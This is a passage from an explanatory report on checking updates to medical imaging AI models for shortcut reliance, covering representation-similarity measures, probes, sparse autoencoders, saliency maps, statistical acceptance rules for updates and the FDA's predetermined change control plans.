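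One unusual image can also produce a false alarm. Davari and colleagues prove that moving a single image's representation far enough from the rest can reduce CKA to a small value, even if all the other representations stay the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes an experiment in which doing this brought CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. Medical collections contain odd images, including a greyed-out one in the NIH chest X-rays, so the manufacturer should check which images contribute most to a low CKA value.

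No CKA value marks the point where drift becomes dangerous. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that the numbers have no intuitive meaning. The survey found that no similarity measure consistently outperformed the others. A manufacturer can set its own limit by repeating a routine update several times with different random seeds and measuring how much CKA varies. A new update that falls well outside that range deserves a closer look.

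### Drift and performance in MedSAM

The best medical evidence that CKA can be useful comes from Haralovic and colleagues' experiments with MedSAM. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder draws the outline inside a box the user provides. The researchers fine-tuned MedSAM in six ways on a collection of 2,594 skin images, then tested it on held-out images from that collection, 200 skin images from another collection, 647 breast ultrasound images and 362 mammograms.

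They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the average change from the original MedSAM. "Prompt tuning" means adding trainable inputs to a frozen encoder, either at the start (shallow) or at every block (deep).

| What the fine-tuning trained | Same skin collection | Other skin collection | Ultrasound and mammograms |
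|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder, all parameters | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| Encoder, with LoRA | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder, all parameters | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Deep prompt tuning, plus decoder | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Shallow prompt tuning, plus decoder | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| Encoder and decoder, with LoRA | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |

Someone who tested only on skin images would have chosen LoRA on both parts, which did worst on ultrasound and mammograms.

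The researchers then used CKA to measure, layer by layer, how similar each fine-tuned version's representations were to the original's. Decoder similarity was informative only on ultrasound and mammograms, where versions with decoder representations closer to the original's kept more of its performance (rank correlation 0.726). The encoder correlation on these images was only 0.091.

The 3,000 observations behind the correlations are not independent, because they share images and a starting model, so Haralovic and colleagues treat their p-values as descriptive. The comparison also doesn't show that decoder drift caused the failures. Full fine-tuning changed the decoder's parameters too but did the least harm, possibly because its learning rate was a tenth of that used for the other methods. The study measured how well the versions worked on new kinds of images but didn't test for shortcuts.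 A version could keep its performance on mammograms while starting to rely on a marker.

Still, the result suggests that a manufacturer could compute CKA on images from each hospital that uses the device, and test the update more thoroughly where CKA is lowest. The images could be unlabelled, because CKA needs no expert outlines or diagnoses. This comparison would be valuable because testing on outside data is uncommon. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of their 705 studies.

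### Probes, and why to refit them

A linear probe can identify what changed, which CKA can't, but only if the tester specifies the cue in advance, such as the presence of a chest drain. The probe is a simple classifier that the tester trains to predict the cue from the representation at one layer. Training a probe at every layer of both versions shows where in each network the cue becomes readable and whether the update made it easier or harder to read.

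The tester has to train new probes for the new version, because a probe trained on the old version may give wrong results. In the first section's example, the old version had the features h₁ = o + m and h₂ = o − m, so a probe could recover the marker as (h₁ − h₂)/2. If an update swaps the two features and the last layer weights them equally, every score stays the same and CKA is 1. But the old probe now returns −m, so its output indicates that the marker is absent whenever it is present. A probe refitted to the new version would recover the marker exactly.

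Fel and colleagues measured this effect in a language model that they trained to rely less on a tendency to agree with users. The original probe direction's AUC for detecting this tendency fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe remained perfect. They also used an erasure method to hide the background in an image model trained to classify birds. The original probe direction then detected the background with an AUC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe with an AUC of 0.59, but a small neural network could still detect it with an AUC above 0.98. Linear probes could detect it again two layers later.

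In both experiments the training targeted the cue, which an ordinary update doesn't do. When Fel and colleagues trained the bird model without such a penalty, the background direction barely moved. An old probe may therefore often still work after a routine update, but the tester has to refit it to know. A sensible routine is to try the old probe, then a new linear probe, then a small neural network, and to repeat this at several layers.

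Even a perfect probe shows only encoding. If the last layer is a weighted sum, the tester can go further and calculate how much the cue moves that sum:

effect = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The w's are the last layer's weights, and the v's are the average changes in the features when the cue appears. In the example with unswapped features, adding the marker changes h₁ by 1 and h₂ by −1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the effect is zero, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2. An update may also enlarge all the sums, so the tester should divide the effect by the sums' standard deviation before comparing versions.

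The v's should come from the average difference between images with and without the cue, not from a probe's weights, because a probe may combine features in whatever way detects the cue best. In the bird experiment, reducing reliance along the direction of the average difference gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% along a probe's direction. The images with and without the cue must otherwise be alike, or the average difference will include signs of the disease. Pairs of X-rays that differ only in a pasted marker meet this condition.

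### The MedCLIP probes

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, used probes to look for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They kept its image encoder frozen and attached 17 probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. The probes predicted a disease, not the possible shortcut. The researchers then compared the probes' confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, between patients with and without a drain, or between images from two makes of scanner.

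Pedersen and colleagues based their expectations on earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, in which noise spread over the image raised confidence in early layers and a small red square raised it in late ones. For pneumothorax in the NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 in patients with the disease but stayed below 0.25 in the others. Among patients without the disease, confidence was higher in those with a drain. They take the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut.

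That evidence is only suggestive. The disease itself may become readable in late layers, and confidence also rose in patients without a drain. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 count as equally confident, so high confidence in healthy patients with a drain could mean either more false alarms or more certainty that they are healthy. The final probe's AUC was also similar with drains (0.840) and without them (0.812).

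In PadChest, a Spanish collection, confidence in pneumothorax rose at block 3, which would fit a shortcut based on scanner noise. But one scanner's images also carried an "R" marker, and the test set included only four pneumothorax patients imaged on that scanner. For enlarged hearts, which had far more cases, the curves showed no sign of a scanner shortcut.

The labels were unreliable as well. Software had labelled the drains in patients without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked five images labelled as drain-free, they found drains in three. PadChest also included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. The study examined only one version of MedCLIP, so it did not test the effect of updates. A manufacturer could train the same probes on two versions and compare the curves, but it would need drain labels that a person has checked.

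### Splitting a representation into readable features

Probes can't find a cue that nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder may help, because it splits a representation into many features that are each easier to interpret. It is a small network that turns each representation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training minimises

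rebuilding error + λ × sum of the sizes of the numbers in the list

where a larger λ leaves fewer numbers above zero. A reviewer looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "chest drain".

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied the method to Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model for mammograms, before and after fine-tuning. The autoencoder expanded 2,048 numbers into 16,384 features. Nakka trained it once, on a version fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits), and used it for both versions so that each feature had the same meaning in both. Replacing the original representations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 0.02.

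After fine-tuning, the average features of images with and without calcifications were further apart, and one feature that had been weak became the main signal for calcifications. Another feature responded to an area of background and was active in both versions, whether or not calcifications were present. Nakka takes this as evidence that the fine-tuned version still partly relies on the background.

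To test which features mattered, Nakka switched groups of them off. Keeping only about ten features preserved nearly all of the AUC in several cases, and switching off more than ten of the leading ones made it fall sharply. However, Nakka didn't switch off the background feature by itself. A feature that is equally active in both classes does little to separate them, so the evidence that the model relies on it is weak. An autoencoder trained on only one version may also miss a cue that only the other represents, so a manufacturer could train it on representations from both.

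Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a shortcut without specifying it in advance. They chose 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. From 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that was given no drain labels, then scored how likely each feature was to represent something other than evidence of the disease. The features it picked included ones for drains, but also for electrode leads, printed text and image borders.

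The researchers then applied their training penalty to the features the language model had picked. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on data balanced for drains. Several versions of their method matched or exceeded the balanced result, which is good evidence that the chosen features included the shortcut. The accuracy figures are rough, since each group had only 25 test patients. To check an update, a manufacturer could pick out the features whose effect on the score grew most and add the non-medical ones to its list of cues to test.

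### What heat maps can and can't reveal

Some heat maps show how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the last image features before the prediction layer, and LIME hides patches of the image and records how the score changes. Comparing the two versions' maps for the same image seems a natural way to spot a new shortcut, and a bright patch over a printed marker is a useful hint of one.

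In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how far such hints can be trusted. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it switched the model's answer to that class in more than 85% of images, and as normal if this happened in fewer than 10%.

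On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of models that relied on the tag matched a map highlighting only the tag fairly well (similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical). But the maps of normal models also partly matched that map (0.46 to 0.61), so the tag can appear bright even when a model doesn't rely on it. On X-rays without the tag, nothing in the maps pointed to the tag. The maps of the two kinds of model did differ on these images with three of the four methods (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39), but two normal models trained separately might differ as much. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

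The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a shortcut, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw an explanation but didn't know which shortcut to look for gave a median of 3, indicating doubt but not rejection. Among people who knew which shortcut to look for, only those shown a method that measures the influence of named concepts rejected the model, with a median of 2. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, but the study gives little reason to rely on people noticing a shortcut they haven't been told to look for.

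*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares the explanations of models with and without a shortcut. Someone testing an update can similarly compare it with the old version, but can't be sure that the old version is free of shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also uses explanation maps to locate shortcuts, and stresses the need to find cues that people can't see.

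Maps can also be unstable. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax. They concluded that using such maps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. *RoentMod* cites studies in which maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers. A map like that can't reveal what an update changed. The check is easy to repeat on one's own model, and a method that fails it should be dropped.

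Passing the check isn't enough. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used Grad-CAM maps that did change when they randomised the weights. They trained two chest X-ray models on the NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions per model at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision they calculated

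concentration = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

In one model, the maps for correct and false positives were about equally concentrated, with median values between 1.55 and 1.67. The false positives should have had low values if they came from relying on the wrong part of the image. Adding concentration to a measure of the model's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. More concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule fitted at the NIH made results worse in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the model's positive answers in Hanoi lowered the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%.

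The study looked for individual errors, not shortcuts, and tested only one way of summarising a map. That summary would also be poor at detecting reliance on a chest drain, because the drain lies inside the chest.

### Tracking explanations during fine-tuning

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measures how much explanations change during fine-tuning, using language models that classify text. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the method calculates how strongly each word influenced the answer in a fixed set of examples, ignoring the sign, and scales the values to add up to 1. Then

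drift = average over the examples of (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the rank correlation between a word's influence in one epoch and in the next, across all the words of an example. Drift is 0 if the order of importance stays the same. The formula would work equally well for two released versions, with image patches in place of words.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models on two public tasks for five epochs. In a second experiment, a made-up word that revealed the label appeared in 80% of the training examples but in none of the validation examples. The share of influence attributed to this word peaked around the third epoch. Validation accuracy stayed between about 84% and 90%, though at that epoch it was 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points lower than in the runs without the planted word. Explanations could therefore reveal a shortcut that accuracy on clean data didn't make obvious.

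The planted word's influence exposed the shortcut, but measuring that influence requires knowing the word. Overall drift is less informative. Dhayalkar defines a "stabilization point" as the first epoch at which the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the median for the whole run. It fell at epoch 3 in every run, with or without the shortcut. In a five-epoch run, this definition always gives epoch 3 if drift falls steadily, so the stabilization point couldn't have distinguished the two experiments.

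### Using these measures when releasing an update

CKA and explanation drift can serve as alarms, as long as the manufacturer knows how much they vary between routine updates. The absence of an alarm doesn't justify skipping any other test. Probes, sparse autoencoders and heat maps are more useful for finding the cause of an alarm or of a failed test with edited images.

| Measure | Best use | What the tester needs |
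|---|---|---|
| CKA | Alarm | Representations from both versions |
| Explanation drift | Alarm | Explanations from both versions for the same cases |
| Refitted probes | Finding which named cue became easier to read | Representations, and labels for the cue |
| Sparse autoencoder | Finding cues that nobody listed | Representations, computing time and a reviewer |
| Heat maps | Suggesting what to edit in the image | The model's internals, or only its scores for LIME |
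| Effect of the cue on the last layer's sum | Finding a cause, and supporting a release decision | Representations, the last layer's weights, and matched images with and without the cue |

The last measure comes closest to evidence for a release decision, because it captures the cue's effect on the score. It should agree with the result of editing the image, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer has probably estimated the direction badly. A refitted probe can also support a release, but only if it is at least as flexible as the last layer and can't detect the marker in the features that enter that layer, even with plenty of images. The last layer then has no marker information to use. This will seldom happen, because most models encode the hospital and the scanner so well.

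A hospital that receives only scores can make its own LIME maps but can't calculate the other internal measures. Before installing the update, it could ask the manufacturer to calculate them for both versions on a sample of the hospital's images.

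## Deciding whether to accept the update

Before testing an update, the manufacturer should write down what it will measure, at which threshold, in which patient groups, and how large a loss it will accept.

### No worse by more than a margin

Few updates improve every measure, so requiring improvement everywhere would block useful ones. The usual requirement, borrowed from drug trials, is non-inferiority, which means that the new version may be worse than the old one by at most a stated margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, ask for non-inferiority on both sensitivity and specificity, and improvement in at least one. Their simulations use a margin of 5 percentage points. For sensitivity, this allows up to five more missed cases per 100 patients with the disease, so the right margin depends on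 how much harm a missed case does.

Suppose a hospital tests an update on 1,000 patients with the disease, 900 imaged on scanner A and 100 on scanner B. Sensitivity rises from 85% to 89% on scanner A and falls from 85% to 65% on scanner B. The new version detects the disease in 866 patients (801 + 65), so overall sensitivity still rises from 85% to 86.6%.

With 100 patients, the exact 95% interval for the new version's sensitivity on scanner B is 55% to 74%. If there are 20 patients and the new version finds 13 of them, the interval is 41% to 85%. The hospital can estimate the change in sensitivity between versions with the same paired calculation used for the pasted marker. The table assumes plausible numbers of patients on whom the versions differ.

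| Diseased patients | Found only by old version | Found only by new version | Change in sensitivity (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, 900 | 18 | 54 | +4.0 | +2.2 to +5.8 |
| Scanner B, 100 | 24 | 4 | −20.0 | −29.6 to −10.4 |
| Both scanners, 1,000 | 42 | 58 | +1.6 | −0.4 to +3.6 |
| Scanner B, if only 20 | 5 | 1 | −20.0 | −42.3 to +2.3 |

With a 5-point margin, the update passes overall because the whole interval lies above −5. It clearly fails on scanner B. If scanner B had supplied only 20 patients, the result would be undecided, even with the same observed loss. The interval for 20 patients is rough because the formula works poorly with so few. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit for each scanner, site and patient group, and enough patients in each to reach a decision.

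### Evidence from every stratum

When a stratum is small, it matters whether the manufacturer has to prove safety or someone else has to prove harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares a lenient rule with a strict one. The lenient rule releases an update unless the data show a loss beyond the margin. The strict rule releases it only if the data rule out such a loss, and otherwise keeps the old version. If the true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10, much like scanner B with 20 patients, the lenient rule releases the update 56% of the time and the strict rule 0.08% of the time.

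More strata make the lenient rule worse, because correcting for many tests makes harm harder to detect. In a simulation with 32 strata and 512 cases in each, one stratum lost slightly more than the margin. The update passed the lenient rule in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%.

The strict rule needs no such correction. To be accepted, a harmful update must pass the test in the stratum where it does harm, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other strata there are. But harmless updates fail more often as strata are added. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent strata, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all of them.

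Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real models that read handwritten digits, and it kept the old version every time. The margin was 3 points, and there were only 35 to 37 test cases per digit. With so few cases, their general-purpose formula allows for an error of about 41 points. Getting that below 3 would take more than 6,600 cases per digit. The paired calculation in the table needs fewer cases but is approximate. If two equally good versions disagree on 10% of diseased patients, a 5-point margin needs at least 154 diseased patients per scanner, and about 314 for an 80% chance of passing. A hospital with fewer diseased patients could pool its cases with those of other hospitals that use the same scanner model.

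A certificate of this kind covers only the strata somebody named in advance, and only patients like those in the test.

### Choosing and judging on the same cases

Developers usually try several candidate updates and propose the one with the best validation score. That score is too high on average, because the best candidate scored well partly by luck on the validation cases. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this leads to accepting a false improvement, defined as an update that did no better than the existing model on separate cases used only for scoring.

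The BRIDGE procedure divides the labelled cases into three parts. It uses two parts to pick the best candidate and the third to evaluate it, then repeats this until it has used each part for evaluation. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples.

| | Accept any gain in validation | BRIDGE |
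|---|---|---|
| False improvements, 11 new datasets | 19.1% of accepted updates | 1.1% |
| False improvements, 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% of accepted updates | 0% |
| Accepted updates per 100 decisions that truly gained over half a point, new datasets | 59.5 | 24.9 |

Small gains were the most likely to be false. When developers accepted every gain, 38% to 64% of those of half a point or less were false, depending on the collection of datasets, compared with 0% to 4% of those above two points.

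The clinical result is weaker than it looks because the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the false improvements came from two US health surveys. When Sunaryono compared the two rules across sources instead of tasks, the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Much of the benefit also comes simply from judging an update on cases that were not used to select it. Setting aside a third of the cases for this purpose gave 1.3% false improvements on the new datasets, but led to only about half as many accepted updates as BRIDGE.

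Whether an update counts as an improvement also depends on the measure. In the clinical tasks, one true positive counted as much as four false positives. Per 1,000 patients, the updates that BRIDGE accepted added 91 true positives and 197 false positives, raising the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386. A hospital that required a minimum specificity might well have refused them.

BRIDGE tests how well a model performs, not what it relies on, so it would probably accept a version that improved by learning a scanner's marker, as long as the marker predicts the disease in the validation cases. The evidence comes mostly from models that use tabular data, and the candidate updates changed the decision threshold or mixed in other models' predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the same error rates hold for fine-tuned imaging models.

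### Patients on whom the versions disagree

Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, and many of them contribute nothing to the comparison. If both versions give a patient the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a procedure on this fact:

|change in accuracy| ≤ share of patients on whom the versions disagree

If the versions disagree on fewer than 1% of patients, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point, and the hospital needs no diagnoses to establish this. If they disagree more often, it needs diagnoses only for a random sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's tests on text, documents and photographs, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels at a 1-point tolerance. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when cases were labelled regardless of disagreement. The choice of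 which cases to label must not depend on the outcome, so labelling only the cases that doctors complained about would bias the result.

Balachandran used no clinical data. A guarantee about accuracy can also mislead when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease and the old and new versions of the model disagree on 1% of all patients, the update could cause the model to miss up to half of the patients with the disease. A clinical version of the test would need a separate bound on sensitivity in each stratum.

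Disagreement also matters to the doctors who use the model, because they learn when to trust it. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, cite research in which updates that made errors on cases the old version handled correctly lowered the performance of the people relying on them. The standard measure, which Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023) describe in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, is

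compatibility = patients both versions got right / patients the old version got right

Among the diseased patients in the two-scanner example, the updated model still detects 747 of the 765 (98%) that the original model detected on scanner A, but only 61 of 85 (72%) on scanner B. A doctor who works with scanner B would see the model miss more than a quarter of the patients it used to detect. For risk scores, this percentage depends on the threshold, and surgeons may use different thresholds for the same operation, so Ötleş and colleagues argue for a measure that uses the scores directly.

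High compatibility isn't always desirable. If the old version used a marker as a shortcut, it got some answers right because of it, and a new version without the shortcut will get some of those wrong. Low compatibility is a reason to look at the affected patients and warn the doctors, but it need not block the release.

### Decline through many small updates

An update that is slightly worse than the current model can pass a non-inferiority test, and so can the next one. Feng and colleagues call the resulting decline bio-creep, after the same problem in drug trials that compare each new drug only with the previous one. They simulated a manufacturer whose updates each lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. Each update is within the 5-point margin, but one that lowers sensitivity followed by one that lowers specificity leaves both measures 1.25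 points lower.

The original model had a sensitivity and specificity of about 79%. Comparing each update only with the last approved version let through about nine updates, and both measures fell to about 72%. When each update was compared with every version approved so far, both ended at about 78%. If updates are compared only with the original, later updates can lose earlier gains. In a simulation where the model first improved from 70% and then alternately declined and improved, comparing only with the original left it at 75%, compared with 80% when updates had to match all earlier approved versions.

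These safeguards assume that patients and data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up paper, points out that the error guarantees no longer hold when patients or data change. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of this problem, where the version that was better at one time was worse later, the safeguarded policy averaged about 69% on both measures, compared with 71% for never updating.

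Better statistics alone won't prevent the decline, because losses within the tolerance add up. Balachandran divides one error allowance among all future updates, which limits the chance of ever certifying an update that loses more than the tolerance. But ten certified updates could still lose 0.9 points each, for a total of 9. Reliance on a marker can grow in the same way. If each update is allowed to raise the share of answers that the marker changes by 2 points, ten updates could raise it by 20. The manufacturer should therefore keep the first version, or at least its outputs on the reference set, and test every update against it as well.

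### When the same fine-tuning gives different results

The result of fine-tuning depends partly on chance, for example on the order of the training cases and the starting values of a new layer. Choi and colleagues studied how often an unlucky run produces a bad model. They fine-tuned nine language models to recognise false answers to questions, using four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was below 0.70.

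The average hid many failures. One combination averaged 0.884, with most runs reaching about 0.97, but 12 of its 59 runs failed. Of the 27 combinations that averaged above 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Results on one dataset were also a poor guide to results on another. A procedure that never failed in 59 runs on its original task failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues.

Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish a "recipe card" with the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − f)ᴺ. That chance drops below 10% at 22 runs if f is 10%, and below 5% at 59 runs if f is 5%. After three runs with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 54% at 90% confidence.

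None of these models read medical images, and the study counted cases of low accuracy rather than reliance on shortcuts. But a manufacturer that fine-tunes a separate version for each hospital repeats the same procedure many times, and one version might rely on a marker that another ignores. The manufacturer could repeat the fine-tuning and count how many of the resulting versions exceed the limit on reliance. Either way, it has to test the exact version it will install. In Sharma's experiment on PAPILA, the correlation between score and age rose by a similar amount in all three fine-tuned versions, so the shift was not specific to one run.

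### Whether reliance needs its own limit

The acceptance rules of Feng, Zhang, Balachandran and Sunaryono set limits on performance but not on reliance. Feng and colleagues defend this by comparing models to drugs, which regulators approve for their effects even when nobody fully understands how they work. Wrong answers harm patients, whatever produced them. Tests of reliance also produce errors, because edits leave traces and signs of age can overlap with signs of disease. On this view, good performance at enough sites and in enough subgroups is sufficient to accept a version, and a limit on reliance could keep a better model from patients.

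The argument for a separate limit is that performance tests measure a model only under the conditions at the time of the test. Unlike a drug's mechanism, the link between a marker and a disease can later change, for example if the hospital reorganises its wards or sets every scanner to print "ICU". Testing at more sites helps only if the shortcut fails at one of them, and the shoulder-position shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found might have worked on their Spanish images too.

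The disagreement depends largely on whether the test set contains enough patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. The earlier version that followed only the marker had a sensitivity of 80%, but it detected none of the diseased patients without the marker. Requiring a minimum sensitivity in that group would reveal the shortcut as reliably as erasing the marker from images. When such patients are too rare or don't exist, the tester has to create the cases by editing images or scanning the same specimen twice.

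The two kinds of limit can also be tied together. In the earlier example, pasting in the marker turned 8% of healthy patients' results positive with the new version. If 20% of healthy patients have the marker today and all of them might have it next year, false alarms would rise by

8% × (100% − 20%) = 6.4 percentage points

A hospital that will accept at most 2 extra false alarms per 100 healthy patients should set its limit on reliance at 2%/0.8 = 2.5%. The limit then caps how much performance can worsen under a foreseeable change.

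That reasoning supports a separate limit for markers, scanners, wards and other cues that can change when the disease does not. It is weaker for age and sex, because a fixed limit on the correlation between score and age could reject a version that detects early disease in older patients. For age, it is better to limit the error rates in each age group and hold a clinical review if the correlation rises.

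### Release, repair or reject

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every stratum passes, and reliance is within its limits | Release |
| A stratum has too few patients to decide | Keep the old version there and collect more cases |
| One scanner fails and the others pass | Keep the old version on that scanner, or repair the update |
| Every stratum passes, but reliance on a marker exceeds its limit | Repair, for example by erasing the marker from the fine-tuning images |
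| Overall accuracy falls beyond the margin, but so does reliance on a shortcut | Compare the versions on patients in whom the cue and the disease come apart |
| Several strata fail, with no such explanation | Reject |

A repaired update is a new candidate, and testing it on the cases that exposed the fault biases the test in its favor. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed a test at the 5% significance level. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. A manufacturer that expects to need up to three attempts can test each at 1.7% or keep a fresh set of cases for each.

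## Writing the tests into a change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to submit a new application to the FDA before releasing an update that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even if the update passes the manufacturer's own tests. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. Updates that follow the plan don't need a new application.

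Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022, although a note by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), dates the first plans to 2020. The most detailed official advice on their contents is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Both it and the August 2025 edition recommend three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

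This is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. An authorised plan is much more binding. Departing from it generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction. A reliance test is therefore more binding in the plan than in a company's internal procedures, which the company can revise more easily.

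### The parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

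The modification protocol sets out the methods. The FDA divides it into four components, and a reliance test needs something from each.

| Component | What the FDA recommends describing | What a reliance test would add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How the manufacturer collects and labels new cases, and keeps test cases away from training | Counts of each suspected cue in patients with and without the disease |
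| Retraining | What triggers it, and which parts of the model may change | Ways to weaken a shortcut, such as erasing markers from the training images |
| Evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Edited images or matched patients, and a limit on the increase in reliance |
| Release | How updates reach users, and how the manufacturer monitors them | The old version's saved outputs on the reference set |

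The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The FDA also recommends testing every new version against both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. Many US devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a PCCP, the law requires the new device to match the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

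### What still needs a new application

A manufacturer cannot use a change control plan to change what a device is for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software flags chest X-rays on which a feeding tube may be misplaced. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to raise its sensitivity and may extend it to new X-ray machines. The manufacturer has to apply again if it also trains the software on the same images to find pneumothorax, even if the new function is just as accurate.

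A change covered by the plan can also require a new application if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed method. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. The FDA says the company must apply again.

Revising the plan itself usually needs authorisation too. This makes a fixed list of cues awkward, because new training data can bring new shortcuts. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by including a rule for adding cues.

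When a manufacturer later applies for another change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan but doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The FDA therefore has its best opportunity to ask for a reliance test when it reviews the plan.

### What the FDA asks about shortcuts

Several questions for manufacturers in an appendix to the 2024 text relate to shortcuts and confounding, although the text uses neither word. The FDA asks how the data will be distributed across sites, scanners and patient characteristics, and whether retraining could introduce bias. It asks which "challenging cases" the manufacturer will test and which high-risk subgroups, such as those defined by acquisition protocol, need separate evaluation. It also asks whether errors in the reference diagnoses might be correlated with the device's errors, which can happen when doctors have seen the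 earlier version's output.

A manufacturer could answer all of these questions with accuracy figures. In the feeding-tube example, the software passes the test on new X-ray machines if its performance is statistically equivalent to its performance on the old ones. A model that relied on a printed marker could meet this criterion if the marker predicted misplaced tubes on both sets of machines.

The guidance therefore allows reliance tests but does not call for them. They fit most naturally under "challenging cases", which could include patients who have the marker without the disease or the disease without the marker. The 2022 law also lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes made under a plan. These could plausibly include a limit on how often a marker changes the model's answer.

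Hospitals may not find out whether a plan contains such a test. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. But manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, and a summary could mention "testing on independent data" without naming any cues. A hospital that wants to know which cues the manufacturer tests should ask before buying.

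### Failed tests and site-specific versions

The FDA recommends that the protocol state what happens when an update misses its acceptance criteria. If the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and the change "will not be implemented". If an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test again.

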